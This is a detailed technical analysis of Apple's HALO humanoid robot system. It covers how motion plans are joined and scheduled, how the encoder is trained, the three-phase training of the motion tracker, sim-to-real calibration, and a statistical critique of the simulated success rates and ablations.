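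The copied section also ends abruptly. Inference-time correction can let the old plan influence later frames with gradually decreasing strength, but the original form of training-time conditioning cannot. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds a similar transition to the training-time method, between the frames the robot must follow and those the network generates freely.

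### The first second, step by step

The Mac starts a new plan every 333 milliseconds, or every ten frames, and takes about 155 milliseconds to compute it. The timeline below starts while the robot is following plan A and leaves out smaller delays, such as those in the camera and the network cable.

| Time | On the Mac mini | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Takes image 1, copies the next 500 ms of plan A and starts plan B | Follows plan A |
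| 155 ms | Finishes plan B | Switches to plan B, which still matches plan A |
| 333 ms | Takes image 2, copies the next 500 ms of plan B and starts plan C | Follows the part of plan B copied from plan A |
| 488 ms | Finishes plan C | Switches to plan C, which still matches plan B |
| 500 ms | Has no plan to compute until 667 ms | Reaches the first frame generated from image 1 |
| 833 ms | Has just finished plan D and has no plan to compute until 1,000 ms | Reaches the first frame generated from image 2 |

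The copied frames make the generator slow to react. Image 1 can't affect the planned pose until 500 milliseconds after the camera took it. If a person steps aside just after image 1, the change first appears in image 2 and affects the planned pose 833 milliseconds after image 1. The delay is therefore between 500 and 833 milliseconds, during which a person walking at one metre per second would move 50 to 83 centimetres. The body may start adjusting slightly earlier because the tracker reads a little way ahead in the plan, and the tracker also responds to the depth camera on its own.

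Computing a plan takes only about five frames, so copying 15 leaves a margin for delays. Even a plan that took the full 333 milliseconds would arrive 167 milliseconds before the copied frames ran out. Black and colleagues instead varied the number of copied steps in training so that one network could handle different delays. A similar network in HALO could copy perhaps eight or ten frames and react about 0.2 seconds sooner. Hu and colleagues don't report trying other lengths, so it's hard to tell whether the robot would stay as steady with fewer copied frames.

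In this timeline, the robot uses only ten of the 135 newly generated frames in each plan before newer ones replace the rest. The unused frames are a reserve. If the Mac stalled for a second, the tracker would still have several seconds of movement to follow, though that movement would be based on an old image.

### Sharing the Mac's graphics processor

The generator and the orchestrator share the Mac's graphics processor, and a single scheduler divides the time between them. Motion plans have priority and a deadline of 333 milliseconds. When one is due, the scheduler can pause the orchestrator's model between layers and resume it afterwards.

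Apple's team measured these times on the M4 Pro:

| Task | Running alone | Sharing the processor |
|---|---|---|
| One motion plan | About 152 ms | About 155 ms |
| One orchestrator decision | About 0.72 s | About 1.46 s |

Without the pausing, a plan could wait up to 0.72 seconds for an orchestrator decision to finish and then take another 0.15 seconds to compute. It would arrive after its 15 copied frames had run out, and the join would fail. With the pausing, sharing delays a plan by only about 3 milliseconds, and nearly all the delay falls on the orchestrator. This seems the right priority, since a late decision about the next subtask is less dangerous than a late plan while the robot is mid-stride.

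The scheduler is supposed to reserve at least 60% of the processor's time for the orchestrator so that it doesn't stall completely, but the published figures suggest that it gets less. Generating three plans a second at 155 milliseconds each takes about 47% of the time, which leaves 53%. The orchestrator's decisions also take twice as long as when it runs alone, which suggests that it gets about half of the processor. Perhaps the generator makes slightly fewer than three plans a second when the orchestrator is busy, or pausing and resuming wastes some time. Neither would matter much to the robot, because the copied frames leave enough slack.

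The timings for the motion plan cover only the model's computation. Fetching the image and sending the plan to the other computer take extra time.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

The standard HALO generator keeps its encoder frozen, but Hu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train Qwen's parameters on the robot data. They updated both its image processor and its language model, at a hundredth of the decoder's learning rate. They write that they did not study this systematically, and they report observations from training the variants and running them on the robot but no success rates.

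Fine-tuning made the robot react faster and move more smoothly, most visibly when it followed a person. Hu and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder's features identify what is in the image but not exactly where it is. A person 39 degrees to one side produces almost the same features as a person at 40 degrees, so the plan barely changes when the person moves slightly.

The low image resolution may contribute to this. The camera's view is 128 degrees wide, so if the software shrinks the full width to 224 pixels, each degree gets fewer than two pixels. If the 64 image tokens form an eight-by-eight grid, each would cover about 16 degrees. However, the robot reacted better with the fine-tuned encoder, which used the same image size, so the small image must retain at least some of the missing detail.

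Fine-tuning brought this improvement, but it also made the robot follow only people who resembled the one digital man it had trained with. With the frozen encoder, the robot had followed many different people in the real world, because Qwen had learned what people look like from a far wider range of images. The team fixed the problem by rendering the same episodes again with many different human models, made with Hunyuan3D, a program that generates 3D objects.

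This fits a wider pattern in robotics. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on robot data, which is much less varied than a vision-language model's original training data, weakens the model's ability to connect words with what is in an image. *MAPS* (2025) tested the parts of such a model separately and found that freezing the vision encoder generally helped, but freezing the language layers brought success close to zero on one benchmark. The language layers in that design produce the robot's actions, so they need to change. HALO uses a separate decoder to produce actions, which is probably why its encoder can stay frozen.

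Fine-tuning also caused the robot to ignore its commands. In Apple's data, a picture with a chair in view usually comes with the instruction to sit on it, so the network learned to get the right answer from the picture alone. To fix this, the team replaced the image with a black frame in 30% of the training examples. A black frame gives no clue to the task, so the network has to use the command to tell sitting from crawling. Hu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model then followed commands again.

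Other researchers have measured how strong this shortcut can be. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from three robot-arm models on a standard set of simulated tasks. One model's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1% and another's from 96.9% to 51.7%, but the third's fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the normal version.

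Fang and colleagues then put the arms in familiar scenes but gave them different tasks from the ones they had practised there. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, carried out the requested task 13.2% of the time and the practised one 60.9% of the time. The researchers tried to correct this by computing one action with the command and another without it, then exaggerating the difference, much as Kimodo's weights do for text prompts. This raised success on the requested tasks to only 21.7%.

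A black frame is an easier test than these scenes because it shows nothing that could draw the robot away from the command. A harder test would show the fine-tuned HALO both a chair and a box and tell it to go to one of them. Hu and colleagues give no figures for such a test, so it is unclear how fully the black frames fixed the problem.

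## How the robot carries out the plan without falling

A motion plan contains only poses, not forces or information about which parts of the body are touching something. People lean forward as they sit down so that their weight stays over their feet until the seat supports it. A planned movement with too little lean can look natural as an animation, but a robot that copied it exactly would fall backwards before reaching the seat.

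The plan can also be wrong about the room. If the seat is lower than the generator estimated, a robot that stopped at the planned height would be left squatting above it. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on uneven ground, where a walk recorded on a flat floor provides a style of movement but doesn't show where to step on a staircase. A planner can also produce movements unlike those the controller was trained on, which the controller can't follow reliably. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "planning-control gap".

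HALO's motion tracker has to cope with all of this. Fifty times a second, it reads the sensors and the next part of the plan and sends a target angle to each of the 29 joints. Each motor then acts like a damped spring attached to its target:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot{q}$ is its speed. The stiffness $k_p$ sets how hard the spring pulls, and the damping $k_d$ sets how strongly the joint resists motion. The network uses the target angle to control the torque, and the joint often never reaches that angle. For example, to hold up the robot's weight, the network can set a target angle straighter than the knee's current one, so that the spring pushes up against gravity.

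### What the tracker can feel and see

The tracker's input includes the last 0.6 seconds of joint angles, joint speeds, tilt readings and its own commands. G1 robots have no pressure sensors where they sit, but a joint that stops well short of its target is probably carrying a load. Liao and colleagues give this as one reason to keep the springs soft, because very stiff joints stay so close to their targets that the difference reveals little about the load.

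The tracker has no sensor for the robot's position in the room, so it can't detect that the robot has drifted, say, 20 centimetres to the left. The motion generator compensates for the drift each time it replans from a new image.

The robot measures depth with a downward-facing RealSense camera, which takes two infrared images from side-by-side viewpoints. Software calculates the distance to a point from how far the point shifts between the images. The camera's built-in software does this badly at close range around furniture, leaving speckles, shadows and holes. Apple's team switched off the camera's infrared dot projector and passed the raw images to LiteAnyStereo, a network of 7.6 million parameters that runs on the Jetson 30 times a second. The software then shrinks the result to a 48-by-84 grid of distances, caps them at 2.5 metres, and takes the logarithm of one plus each distance.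 A one-centimetre difference therefore changes the input about three times as much at 20 centimetres as at 2.5 metres.

*DPL* (2025), a walking system that also relies on depth images, addresses the same flaws by adding imitation camera faults to its simulated images so that the controller learns to tolerate them. HALO mostly cleans the real images instead, though its simulated images also contain some noise.

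Depth is clearly useful when the robot crouches under a table or steps over a threshold, but its role in sitting is less obvious. The robot turns its back to the chair before it sits, so the seat is out of view of a forward-facing camera at the moment of contact, and the tracker keeps no history of depth images. The robot can use depth during the approach and the turn, but for the last few centimetres it presumably has to sense the seat through its joints. Hu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors for tasks like this, in which the robot touches something it can't see.

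They also claim, too broadly, that general-purpose trackers, which can follow any movement given to them, lacked perception until HALO. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had built sensing into whole-body motion tracking by January, and the tracker from Wang and colleagues adapts a wide range of human movements to the terrain around the robot. The HALO paper's narrower claim fits better: no earlier system had paired a tracker that has perception with a whole-body plan generated entirely on the robot.

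### Three phases of training

Hu and colleagues report that training one network on all the skills directly from depth images failed. The skills involve very different contacts and reward sizes, and rendering depth images slows down the early trial and error. They split the training into three phases instead. The last column below is the product of their settings, assuming 50 decisions per second of simulated time.

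| Phase | What the network receives besides the plan | How it learns | Simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three experts | Exact positions and speeds, and a map of surface heights | Reinforcement learning | 6.2 years each |
| 2. One student | Depth images and proprioception | Copying the experts | 2.5 years |
| 3. The same student | Depth images and proprioception | Reinforcement learning | 12.5 years |

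Thousands of simulated robots practise at once, so each expert needs only one graphics processor and the last phase needs four H100s.

Other experiments support starting with experts. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, trained a simulated G1 to get over obstacles using depth images. At walking speed, a network trained from scratch cleared a 36-centimetre obstacle in 95% of trials but a 58-centimetre one in only 7%. A student network taught by experts cleared the higher obstacle in 99% of trials. However, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, found that a teacher helped only slightly when they trained a G1 tracker without cameras. Most tracking errors fell by 3 to 8%, and one rose by 8%. The extra phases therefore seem worthwhile mainly because HALO's tracker uses depth.

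#### Experts with full knowledge of the simulator

One of the tracker's experts handles walking, doors, crouching and crawling, another handles pushing, and the third handles sitting. They learn from the synthetic episodes and from LAFAN1, a set of motion-capture recordings of people.

The experts receive information that no real robot has, including exact speeds and the positions of 14 body parts. They also receive a grid of 187 surface heights covering 1.6 by 1 metres. Because the geometry is provided directly, their training can focus on movement.

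The reward has six terms for following the plan, each with a maximum of 1. The term for the pelvis's position is

$$r = e^{-\lVert \Delta p \rVert^2 / 0.3^2}$$

where $\Delta p$ is the distance in metres between the planned and actual positions. An error of 10 centimetres still earns 0.89, but one of 30 centimetres earns 0.37 and one of 60 centimetres almost nothing. The other terms cover the pelvis's orientation and the positions, orientations and speeds of the 14 body parts. Penalties discourage jerky commands, sliding feet and joints near their limits. There is also a penalty of 0.1 for contact anywhere except the hands and feet. Taken literally, this penalises the robot for sitting, but 0.1 is small next to a possible 6 points for following the plan.

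Each training attempt starts at a random point in a movement, more often at points where earlier attempts failed. Wu and colleagues report that without this focus on hard parts, their expert for climbing a high wall never learned anything useful. An attempt ends early if the pelvis strays more than half a metre from the plan.

HALO's reward has no term for correcting a mistaken plan. It rewards the tracker for staying close to the plan, and favors departing from it only when the robot would otherwise fall, incur a penalty or fail to move an object. Wang and colleagues trained for corrections more directly. They altered recorded movements to fit stairs and other terrain, trained a teacher on the altered versions, and then trained a student to make the same corrections when given the originals. In their training logs, this raised tracking success from 27.3% to 55.1%. HALO's method is simpler,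 but it gives less reason to expect that the tracker can recover from a badly wrong plan.

#### Why copying the pose doesn't push the box

Rewarding the robot's pose alone isn't enough for pushing. If the robot stops 15 centimetres short of the box, then leans forward and moves its arms exactly as planned, all six reward terms can still be high even though the box hasn't moved.

In *ResMimic*, Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in four simulated tasks with boxes and chairs. A controller trained only to reproduce human movements succeeded in 10% of trials on average. Adding a second network that corrected the controller's actions raised success to 92.5%. Besides the change in reward, the second network also received the object's exact position and intended path, which HALO's finished tracker does not receive.

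HALO's pushing expert earns extra reward when the box is close to where it should be at that moment, but the program multiplies this reward by a factor that depends on the hands:

$$g_{\text{hand}} = e^{-(d_{\text{hand}}/0.3)^2}$$

Here $d_{\text{hand}}$ is the distance in metres from the nearer wrist to the box. The factor is 0.37 at 30 centimetres and below 0.02 at 60. The robot therefore gets almost no reward for the box if it stands back, even while the box is still in its correct starting place, or if it kicks the box forward with its hands held away. To get the reward, it has to bring a hand close and keep the box moving along the intended path.

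If the distance is measured to the centre of the box, a wrist against the side of this half-metre box is still about 25 centimetres away, and the factor is only about 0.5. The formula uses only the nearer wrist, so the pose terms have to make the robot use both hands.

The finished tracker never receives the name of the task. It has to infer from the plan, the depth image and the resistance in the robot's arms that a movement involves leaning on something. Hu and colleagues list the limited information passed from the generator to the tracker as a limitation, and suggest also passing the intended result, such as where the box should end up.

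#### One student with the robot's own sensors

In the second phase, one student network learns to imitate the experts without their privileged information. If it trained only on the experts' runs, it would have examples only of situations the experts get into. Its own small errors would soon put the robot in positions for which the student had no example, and the errors would grow.

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the student acts and an expert supplies the action it would have taken in the same situation. In HALO, the experts control 20% of the practice runs and the student controls the other 80%. The early student falls over a lot, so the expert runs ensure that it also sees how a movement should finish. Training minimises the distillation loss:

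$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,t}\left[\left\lVert \mu_{\text{student}}(o_{i,t}) - \mu_{k(i)}(o^{*}_{i,t})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

For simulated robot $i$ at time $t$, $o$ is what the onboard sensors would measure and $o^{*}$ is the expert's fuller information. The two $\mu$ terms are the actions that the student and the expert choose, and the loss is the average squared difference between them.

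The index $k(i)$ assigns each simulated robot to the expert for its current skill. Without it, the student might have to match several experts at once. A walking expert would straighten the knees to stop the body from sinking, whereas a sitting expert would let them bend. Averaging them could leave the robot half-crouched, which is useless for either task.

The simulated depth images also have to show the robot's own body. Many simulators leave it out when they calculate depth, so a student trained on their images would never have seen the knees and forearms that appear in the real robot's camera images. HALO uses a method from *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) that traces each camera ray against both the room and the moving robot and keeps the nearer hit. With 1,024 simulated robots and one camera each, *RPL*'s renderer took 1.3 seconds per training iteration, while existing renderers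 that included moving bodies took at least 5.3 seconds.

#### More practice after the copying

A student that only copies can't do better than its teachers, and it usually does worse because it has less information. The loss also penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they lead to a fall.

In one example of this from Wu and colleagues, a student trained only to copy experts got over a 76-centimetre wall at walking speed in 3% of simulated trials, compared with 95% for one trained with both copying and reinforcement learning. The copying student put its hands in the right place but then stalled because it didn't produce the burst of torque needed to lift its body. The burst lasts only a few steps, so making it slightly too weak barely affects the average error.

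Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on slopes, stairs and stepping stones, where copying alone did better than the combination on every type of terrain. The tasks may explain the difference, since walking on stairs rarely depends on one explosive movement. HALO's skills seem closer to walking on stairs than to the wall task, so the benefit of the third phase is hard to predict from other robots. Hu and colleagues don't publish a comparison of HALO with and without that phase.

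In this phase, the student trains with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the network. PPO also uses a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A$ is roughly how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

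Pushing brings extra rewards for the box, so its totals are on a different scale from those for walking. A single critic would have to predict both, and the skill with the larger numbers could dominate the updates. HALO gives each of the three skill families its own critic, which starts as a copy of the critic that trained the corresponding expert. The program then rescales the advantages within each family:

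$$A_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{A - m_k}{s_k + \varepsilon}$$

For skill family $k$, $m_k$ is the average advantage and $s_k$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the advantages vary. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose pushing has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8, while walking has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. An unusually good push and step, with advantages of 10 and 2.5, both become 1. Without this normalization, the push would count four times as much as the step, and the robot might get better at pushing while its walking got worse.

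The critics can use the simulator's exact information because the robot doesn't need them after training. HALO's third phase has no copying term, which carries a risk. Wu and colleagues found that when they stopped the copying entirely and continued with reinforcement learning alone, their robot often developed jittery, unnatural movements. HALO relies on the rewards for following the plan and the penalty on jerky commands to prevent this.

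### Making the simulated robot resemble the real one

#### Soft joints

The stiffness and damping of each joint come from formulas that Liao and colleagues introduced for humanoid tracking, based on older work on legged robots:

$$k_p = I\omega^2, \qquad k_d = 2\zeta I\omega$$

Here $I$ is the effective inertia of the motor's rotor at the joint, after accounting for the gears. The natural frequency $\omega$ is 10 cycles per second (62.8 radians per second), and the damping ratio $\zeta$ is 2. A ratio of 1 is just enough to stop a spring from overshooting. Liao and colleagues chose 2 because $I$ leaves out the weight of the limb, so the joint's actual damping ratio is lower than the value used in the formula.

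Amadio and Mingo Hoffman list a stiffness of about 99 newton-metres per radian for the G1's knee, based on these formulas. A knee 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target therefore gets about 10 newton-metres of torque. Other projects use a hand-picked stiffness of 150 for the same knee.

They compared the two settings in simulation and on a real G1. In simulation, the robot followed movements about equally well with either, but the stiffer joints raised peak torque by 13% overall and by 41% in the upper body. When the real robot crouched, peak torque was 75.2 newton-metres with the stiffer joints and 54.5 with the softer ones, and the stiffer joints also made the ankles oscillate more. The hardware result comes from a single matched movement, but it agrees with the simulation.

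#### Measured motors and delays

Apple's team replayed fixed commands on the real G1 and recorded how each joint moved. It then adjusted the stiffness, damping, inertia, torque limits and delay of the simulated joints until they moved similarly. The standard G1 models left out the battery, gave the hip motors too little inertia and applied commands without delay.

The real motors delivered only 78 to 90% of the commanded stiffness, and the control loop had a delay of 25 to 30 milliseconds. The tracker sends a command every 20 milliseconds, so it sends each command before the previous one takes effect. A controller trained without the delay would keep correcting errors that an earlier command was about to fix.

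The adjustments cut joint tracking error from 26.9% to 10.1% on robot movements that the team had kept out of the fitting. They also reduced the error in short-term predictions of walking by about a third. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of movements or explain what the percentages are relative to. These results show that the simulator became more accurate, but it is unknown how many falls this prevented, because there is no published trial of a tracker trained on the unadjusted model.

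Another project called *HALO*, led from Zhejiang University, also fits its simulator to real data, because its robots carry unknown loads that change how their bodies respond. Apple's G1 carries a known load, the Mac mini, so Apple's team could include it in the measurements.

#### Varying what can't be measured

The program varies the simulated physics narrowly in the first two phases, so that the experts learn precise movements, and more widely in the third. In the third phase, stiffness varies by 15% either way, torque limits range from 80 to 105% of the measured value, and the command delay ranges from 15 to 40 milliseconds. The program also changes the weights of the limbs and shoves the robot at up to half a metre per second. Floors range from slippery to grippy throughout training, but soft floors appear only in the third phase.

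The program also adds faults to the simulated depth images. It shifts the camera by up to 2.5 centimetres and 2.5 degrees, delays images by one to three frames, blanks out 3% of the pixels and blocks part of the view with up to two random rectangles. It also hides up to 12 of the image's 84 columns, at the sides. Zhang and colleagues introduced this last measure so that a robot trained on wide stairs wouldn't depend on seeing their full width.

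#### Braking with the knees

When a robot lowers itself quickly, its knee motors resist the movement and absorb energy, much as an electric car's motor does when the car brakes. If a motor absorbs too much energy, its protection against excessive current can shut it off. In a simulator without that protection, the robot can drop and catch itself without any risk of a motor shutting off this way.

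HALO therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$10 \sum_{\text{knees}} \frac{\max(0,\; -\tau\dot{q} - 150)^2}{500^2}$$

The product $\tau\dot{q}$ is the mechanical power in watts, which is negative when the motor is braking. The first 150 watts are not penalized. A knee that brakes with 100 newton-metres while bending at 4 radians per second absorbs 400 watts. The penalty is then 2.5 points, which offsets a large part of the 6 available for following the plan. At 200 watts the penalty is only 0.1 points.

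This idea comes from *OmniXtreme* (2026), in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues taught a G1 to do flips and breakdancing. They added their measures one at a time on the real robot and rated each combination only as stable, unstable or failing. Realistic motor limits were enough to make flips stable, but breakdancing also needed wider randomization. Acrobatic moves kept triggering the power protection until the team added the braking penalty. HALO's robot sits and crouches much more gently than it would land a flip, and Hu and colleagues report no trial without the penalty, so the penalty may be more of a precaution than a necessity.

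### What the team saw on the hardware

Hu and colleagues also compared versions of the tracker on the robot in homes and outdoors. Their observations about floors and smoothness are plausible and specific, but the team published no success rates, trial counts or controlled test to support them.

A tracker trained only on rigid floors worked well on wood, tile and cement but poorly on thick carpet. The robot's feet sank one or two centimetres into the pile, and the tracker responded as if the robot were tipping over. The robot kept shuffling its feet, or caught a toe while turning on the spot. With trackers that hadn't been trained on slippery floors, the robot's feet slid on dusty wood and smooth laminate as it slowed down or turned. According to the team, varying both friction and softness in training, along with the penalty on sliding feet, fixed both problems.

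Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tried something similar with a G1 on a soft mattress. Their tracker was trained only on rigid ground, but the robot kept its balance through squats and arm movements with both feet down. They judged that walking stably on the mattress would still need dedicated training. This demonstration was also informal, but it suggests that soft ground is mainly a problem when the robot lifts a foot.

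For anyone who wants to repeat the work, the most important observation is about smoothness. Among the versions of the network saved during training, the penalty for changing commands abruptly was a much better guide to stability on the real robot than reward in simulation, which was only weakly related to it. Hu and colleagues give no correlation for either measure. Without enough of the smoothness penalty and some random delay in training, the ankles and wrists vibrated audibly, because rapid commands interacted with the motors' delay and friction. Wu and colleagues similarly found in parkour that jittery movements often transferred badly to the robot even when they never failed in simulation.

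If this holds more widely, the version with the highest simulated reward may not be the steadiest. A laboratory can discard the jerky versions first, but it still has to test the rest on a real robot and watch how its ankles move.

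## What the tests in simulation show

Simulation lets a team run thousands of trials and change one part of a system at a time, although simulated reward was a poor predictor of how steady the real robot would be. Hu and colleagues tested each of HALO's six skills 10 times in each of 100 held-out rooms, for 6,000 trials in all. They also ran 7,000 trials of sitting with altered versions of HALO.

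The trials took place in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator from Nvidia's Isaac Lab, where the tracker had trained. This is a sensible precaution, because a network can learn to exploit a quirk in one simulator's physics and then fail elsewhere. Nearly all the software was the same as on the physical robot. MuJoCo ran in real time, so the simulated robot kept moving during the 150 milliseconds the motion generator took to produce a plan.

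The images changed much less than the physics. MuJoCo's images of the baked rooms differ from Blender's by about 1.5 grey levels out of 255, and Isaac Sim's by about 2. The test rooms therefore looked similar to the training rooms, although their layouts were new.

It's less clear where the door trials took place, because the 100 held-out rooms are single rooms with no doorway. Hu and colleagues write that every test used an unseen space, but they don't describe a separate set of door scenes for testing.

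### What counted as a success

| Skill | Requirement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | The robot stops within 1 metre of the named object | 98% |
| Crouch | It passes under the table without hitting it, stands up and stops on the far side | 95% |
| Push a box | The box moves at least 0.3 metres during the push | 93% |
| Pass a half-open door | It gets through without hitting the door and stands still inside, clear of the door's swing | 91% |
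| Sit | It ends up seated within 0.9 metres of the chair, with its pelvis 0.35 to 0.68 metres above the floor and its torso within 40 degrees of upright | 84% |
| Crawl | Same as for crouching | 84% |

A fall at any point also counts as a failure. The average success rate over the six skills is 91%, the same as on the real robot.

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. In training, the robot starts each walk to an object two to four metres away, with the object in view. If the tests began the same way, a robot that started two metres from a box had to walk only one metre towards it to pass. A push counts as a success whichever direction the box moves.

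The sitting rule doesn't require the robot to touch the seat. The planned path ends 55 centimetres in front of the chair, so a robot that squatted there and kept its balance could meet all the numerical limits. This probably happened rarely, because a seated pose puts the robot's weight behind its feet, so a robot that missed the seat would normally fall backwards. But the rule treats perching on the edge of the chair the same as sitting squarely on it.

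Sitting and crawling account for about 320 of the roughly 550 failures. Both require the robot to put its weight on something other than its feet. That may be why they are harder, but Hu and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause.

Apple's team ran 1,000 trials per skill, so the sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 2.3 percentage points for sitting and 0.9 for walking to an object. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks.

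However, these intervals assume that the trials are independent, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials with a shared set-up may not be. If a chair stands in an awkward corner, for example, the robot may fail to sit on it in all ten trials. In the worst case, ten trials in a room provide no more information than one, and the interval for sitting widens to about 7 points either side. The true margin lies between the original one and this one, and results for each room would show where. Even in the worst case, sitting is clearly harder than walking to an object.

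### Changing one part at a time

All the ablations tested the sitting skill. This was reasonable, because a skill that already had a 98% success rate would leave little room to see an improvement, but the results may not apply to the other five skills. The tests would have been hard to run on the real robot, because one altered version failed in 760 of its 1,000 trials and hundreds of falls would break a G1.

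The table compares each altered version with the full system, which succeeded in 84% of trials. The last two columns show the difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance would typically produce. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they treat a difference as real. The last column shows the ratio under the worst-case assumption that each room counts as a single trial.

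| Altered version | Success rate | Difference | Standard errors, independent trials | Standard errors, one per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 training rooms instead of 1,000 | 81% | −3 points | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 training rooms | 64% | −20 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 training room | 43% | −41 | 21 | 6.7 |
| Plans joined at inference time | 66% | −18 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Plans not joined | 24% | −60 | 34 | 11 |
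| Regression decoder | 19% | −65 | 38 | 12 |
| No depth camera | 74% | −10 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

Most of these differences are too large to be sampling error under either assumption. The main exception is the difference between 100 and 1,000 rooms.

### How many rooms the robot needs

For this comparison, Apple's team placed the movements in fewer rooms but kept the rest of the system the same. With 1,000 training rooms, each contains about 25 of the roughly 25,000 sitting episodes, whereas a single room would contain all of them.

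Even the version trained in one room sat down successfully in 43% of trials in unfamiliar rooms, probably largely because the frozen encoder could already recognise chairs. Increasing the number of training rooms from one to 100 raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, and the next 900 rooms added only 3.

The calculation for those last 3 points is

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.81}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1000} + \dfrac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1000}}} \approx 1.8$$

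The 95% interval for the benefit runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of 6.3. The published percentages are also rounded, so the measured difference could be from 2 to 4 points, or 1.2 to 2.4 standard errors.

According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per version to reliably distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%. The formula behind that figure gives about 2,500 per version for 81% and 84%, two and a half times as many as Apple's team ran.

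The team might be able to get a clearer answer from the trials it already has. It tested both versions in the same 100 rooms, and if they also started from the same positions, each trial of one version has a matching trial of the other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how the precision of such a paired comparison depends on how often one version succeeds and the other fails. A net gain of 30 successes is about 1.8 standard errors if the outcomes differ in 290 of 1,000 pairs, which is roughly what unrelated trials would produce, but 3 standard errors if they differ in only 100.

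Training also involves some luck. A network retrained on the same data from different random starting values usually performs slightly differently, and Hu and colleagues report no repeat training runs. More trials of the same two networks wouldn't show whether the 3 points came from the extra rooms or from a good training run.

A thousand rooms may still be worth generating, since the extra 900 took at most about 6,000 processor-hours and every skill except passing through doors can use them. But there is little evidence here that sitting needs a thousand homes.

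In other studies, the benefit of extra scenes has depended on the task. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), robots trained on kitchen tasks in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens succeeded in 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of trials in new kitchens. As with HALO, most of the gain came early. *ProcTHOR* (2022) trained navigation networks in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulated houses, and success in a separate set of simulated rooms kept rising, from 28.7% to 42.0%, 53.0% and 64.9%. Navigating a house depends more on the layout than sitting on a nearby chair does, so a future HALO that searched for things might need to train in many more rooms.

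Testing HALO in its training rooms would also have been useful. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) tested robots in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. As the number of training scenes increased to 50 with no added computing power, success rose in the unfamiliar scenes and fell in the familiar ones. If HALO also sits down only 84% of the time in rooms it trained in, its remaining failures have little to do with unfamiliar rooms, and adding more training rooms won't fix them.

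### Joining the plans

Without any joining, success fell from 84% to 24%. The robot changes plans three times a second, or around 21 times in a sitting episode of about seven seconds. If the jolt at each change carried the same risk, an extra 6% chance of failure per change would be enough to cause that drop.

Joining plans at inference time raised success back to 66%, still 18 points below HALO's own method. Black and colleagues found almost no gap on real robot arms, but a jolt that wouldn't disrupt an arm bolted to a table can make a walking robot fall. Inference-time correction is also slower, and because the simulator ran in real time, the delay hurt its results. Hu and colleagues don't report how long the delay was, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap would remain on a faster computer.

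### The regression decoder

The version with the regression decoder, which predicts the finished plan directly, had the worst result, succeeding in 19% of trials. But it also lacked the smooth joins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect.

The fairer comparison is with the flow-matching version that also had no joins, which succeeded in 24% of trials. This reduces the difference from 65 points to 5, or 2.7 standard errors if the trials are independent and 0.9 if each room counts once. A cleaner test would have been to give the regression decoder the 15 committed frames as an extra input and train it to continue from them.

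Another study also gives reason to doubt that regression is as bad as the 19% result makes it look. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with flow matching on 28 robot-learning benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most benchmarks. Flow matching had a clear advantage mainly on tasks that need high precision, such as hanging up a tool, where it succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%.

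They also questioned the usual explanation for flow matching's success, which is that it can choose between two good routes. When they averaged 64 actions from a flow-matching network and executed the average, success on the tool task fell only from 80% to 76%. If the network had been choosing between very different routes, the average should have failed much more often. HALO's training paths probably contain few such choices, because a planner draws one smooth curve from each starting point to the chair.

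Pan and colleagues think flow matching helps because its actions stay plausible in unfamiliar situations. This fits what Apple's team saw outside the training distribution, where the regression decoder's plans kept the rough path but lost the details of the joint movements, and the feet slid. Flow matching may well be the better choice for HALO, but the 65-point drop makes the evidence for it look much stronger than it is.

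### Sitting without depth

Without the depth image, the tracker still succeeded in 74% of trials, using the plan and its joint sensors. Adding depth prevented roughly four in ten of the failures seen without it, a useful improvement for a skill that ends with the robot's back to the seat.

The effect is 5.5 standard errors if the trials are independent but only 1.7 in the worst case, so its size is less certain than it looks. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they trained a separate tracker without depth or removed the depth image from the finished one. A tracker that had learned to rely on depth would probably do worse without it than one trained without it. Crouching and crawling would have been a better test, because the robot has to pass under an edge that its depth camera can see.

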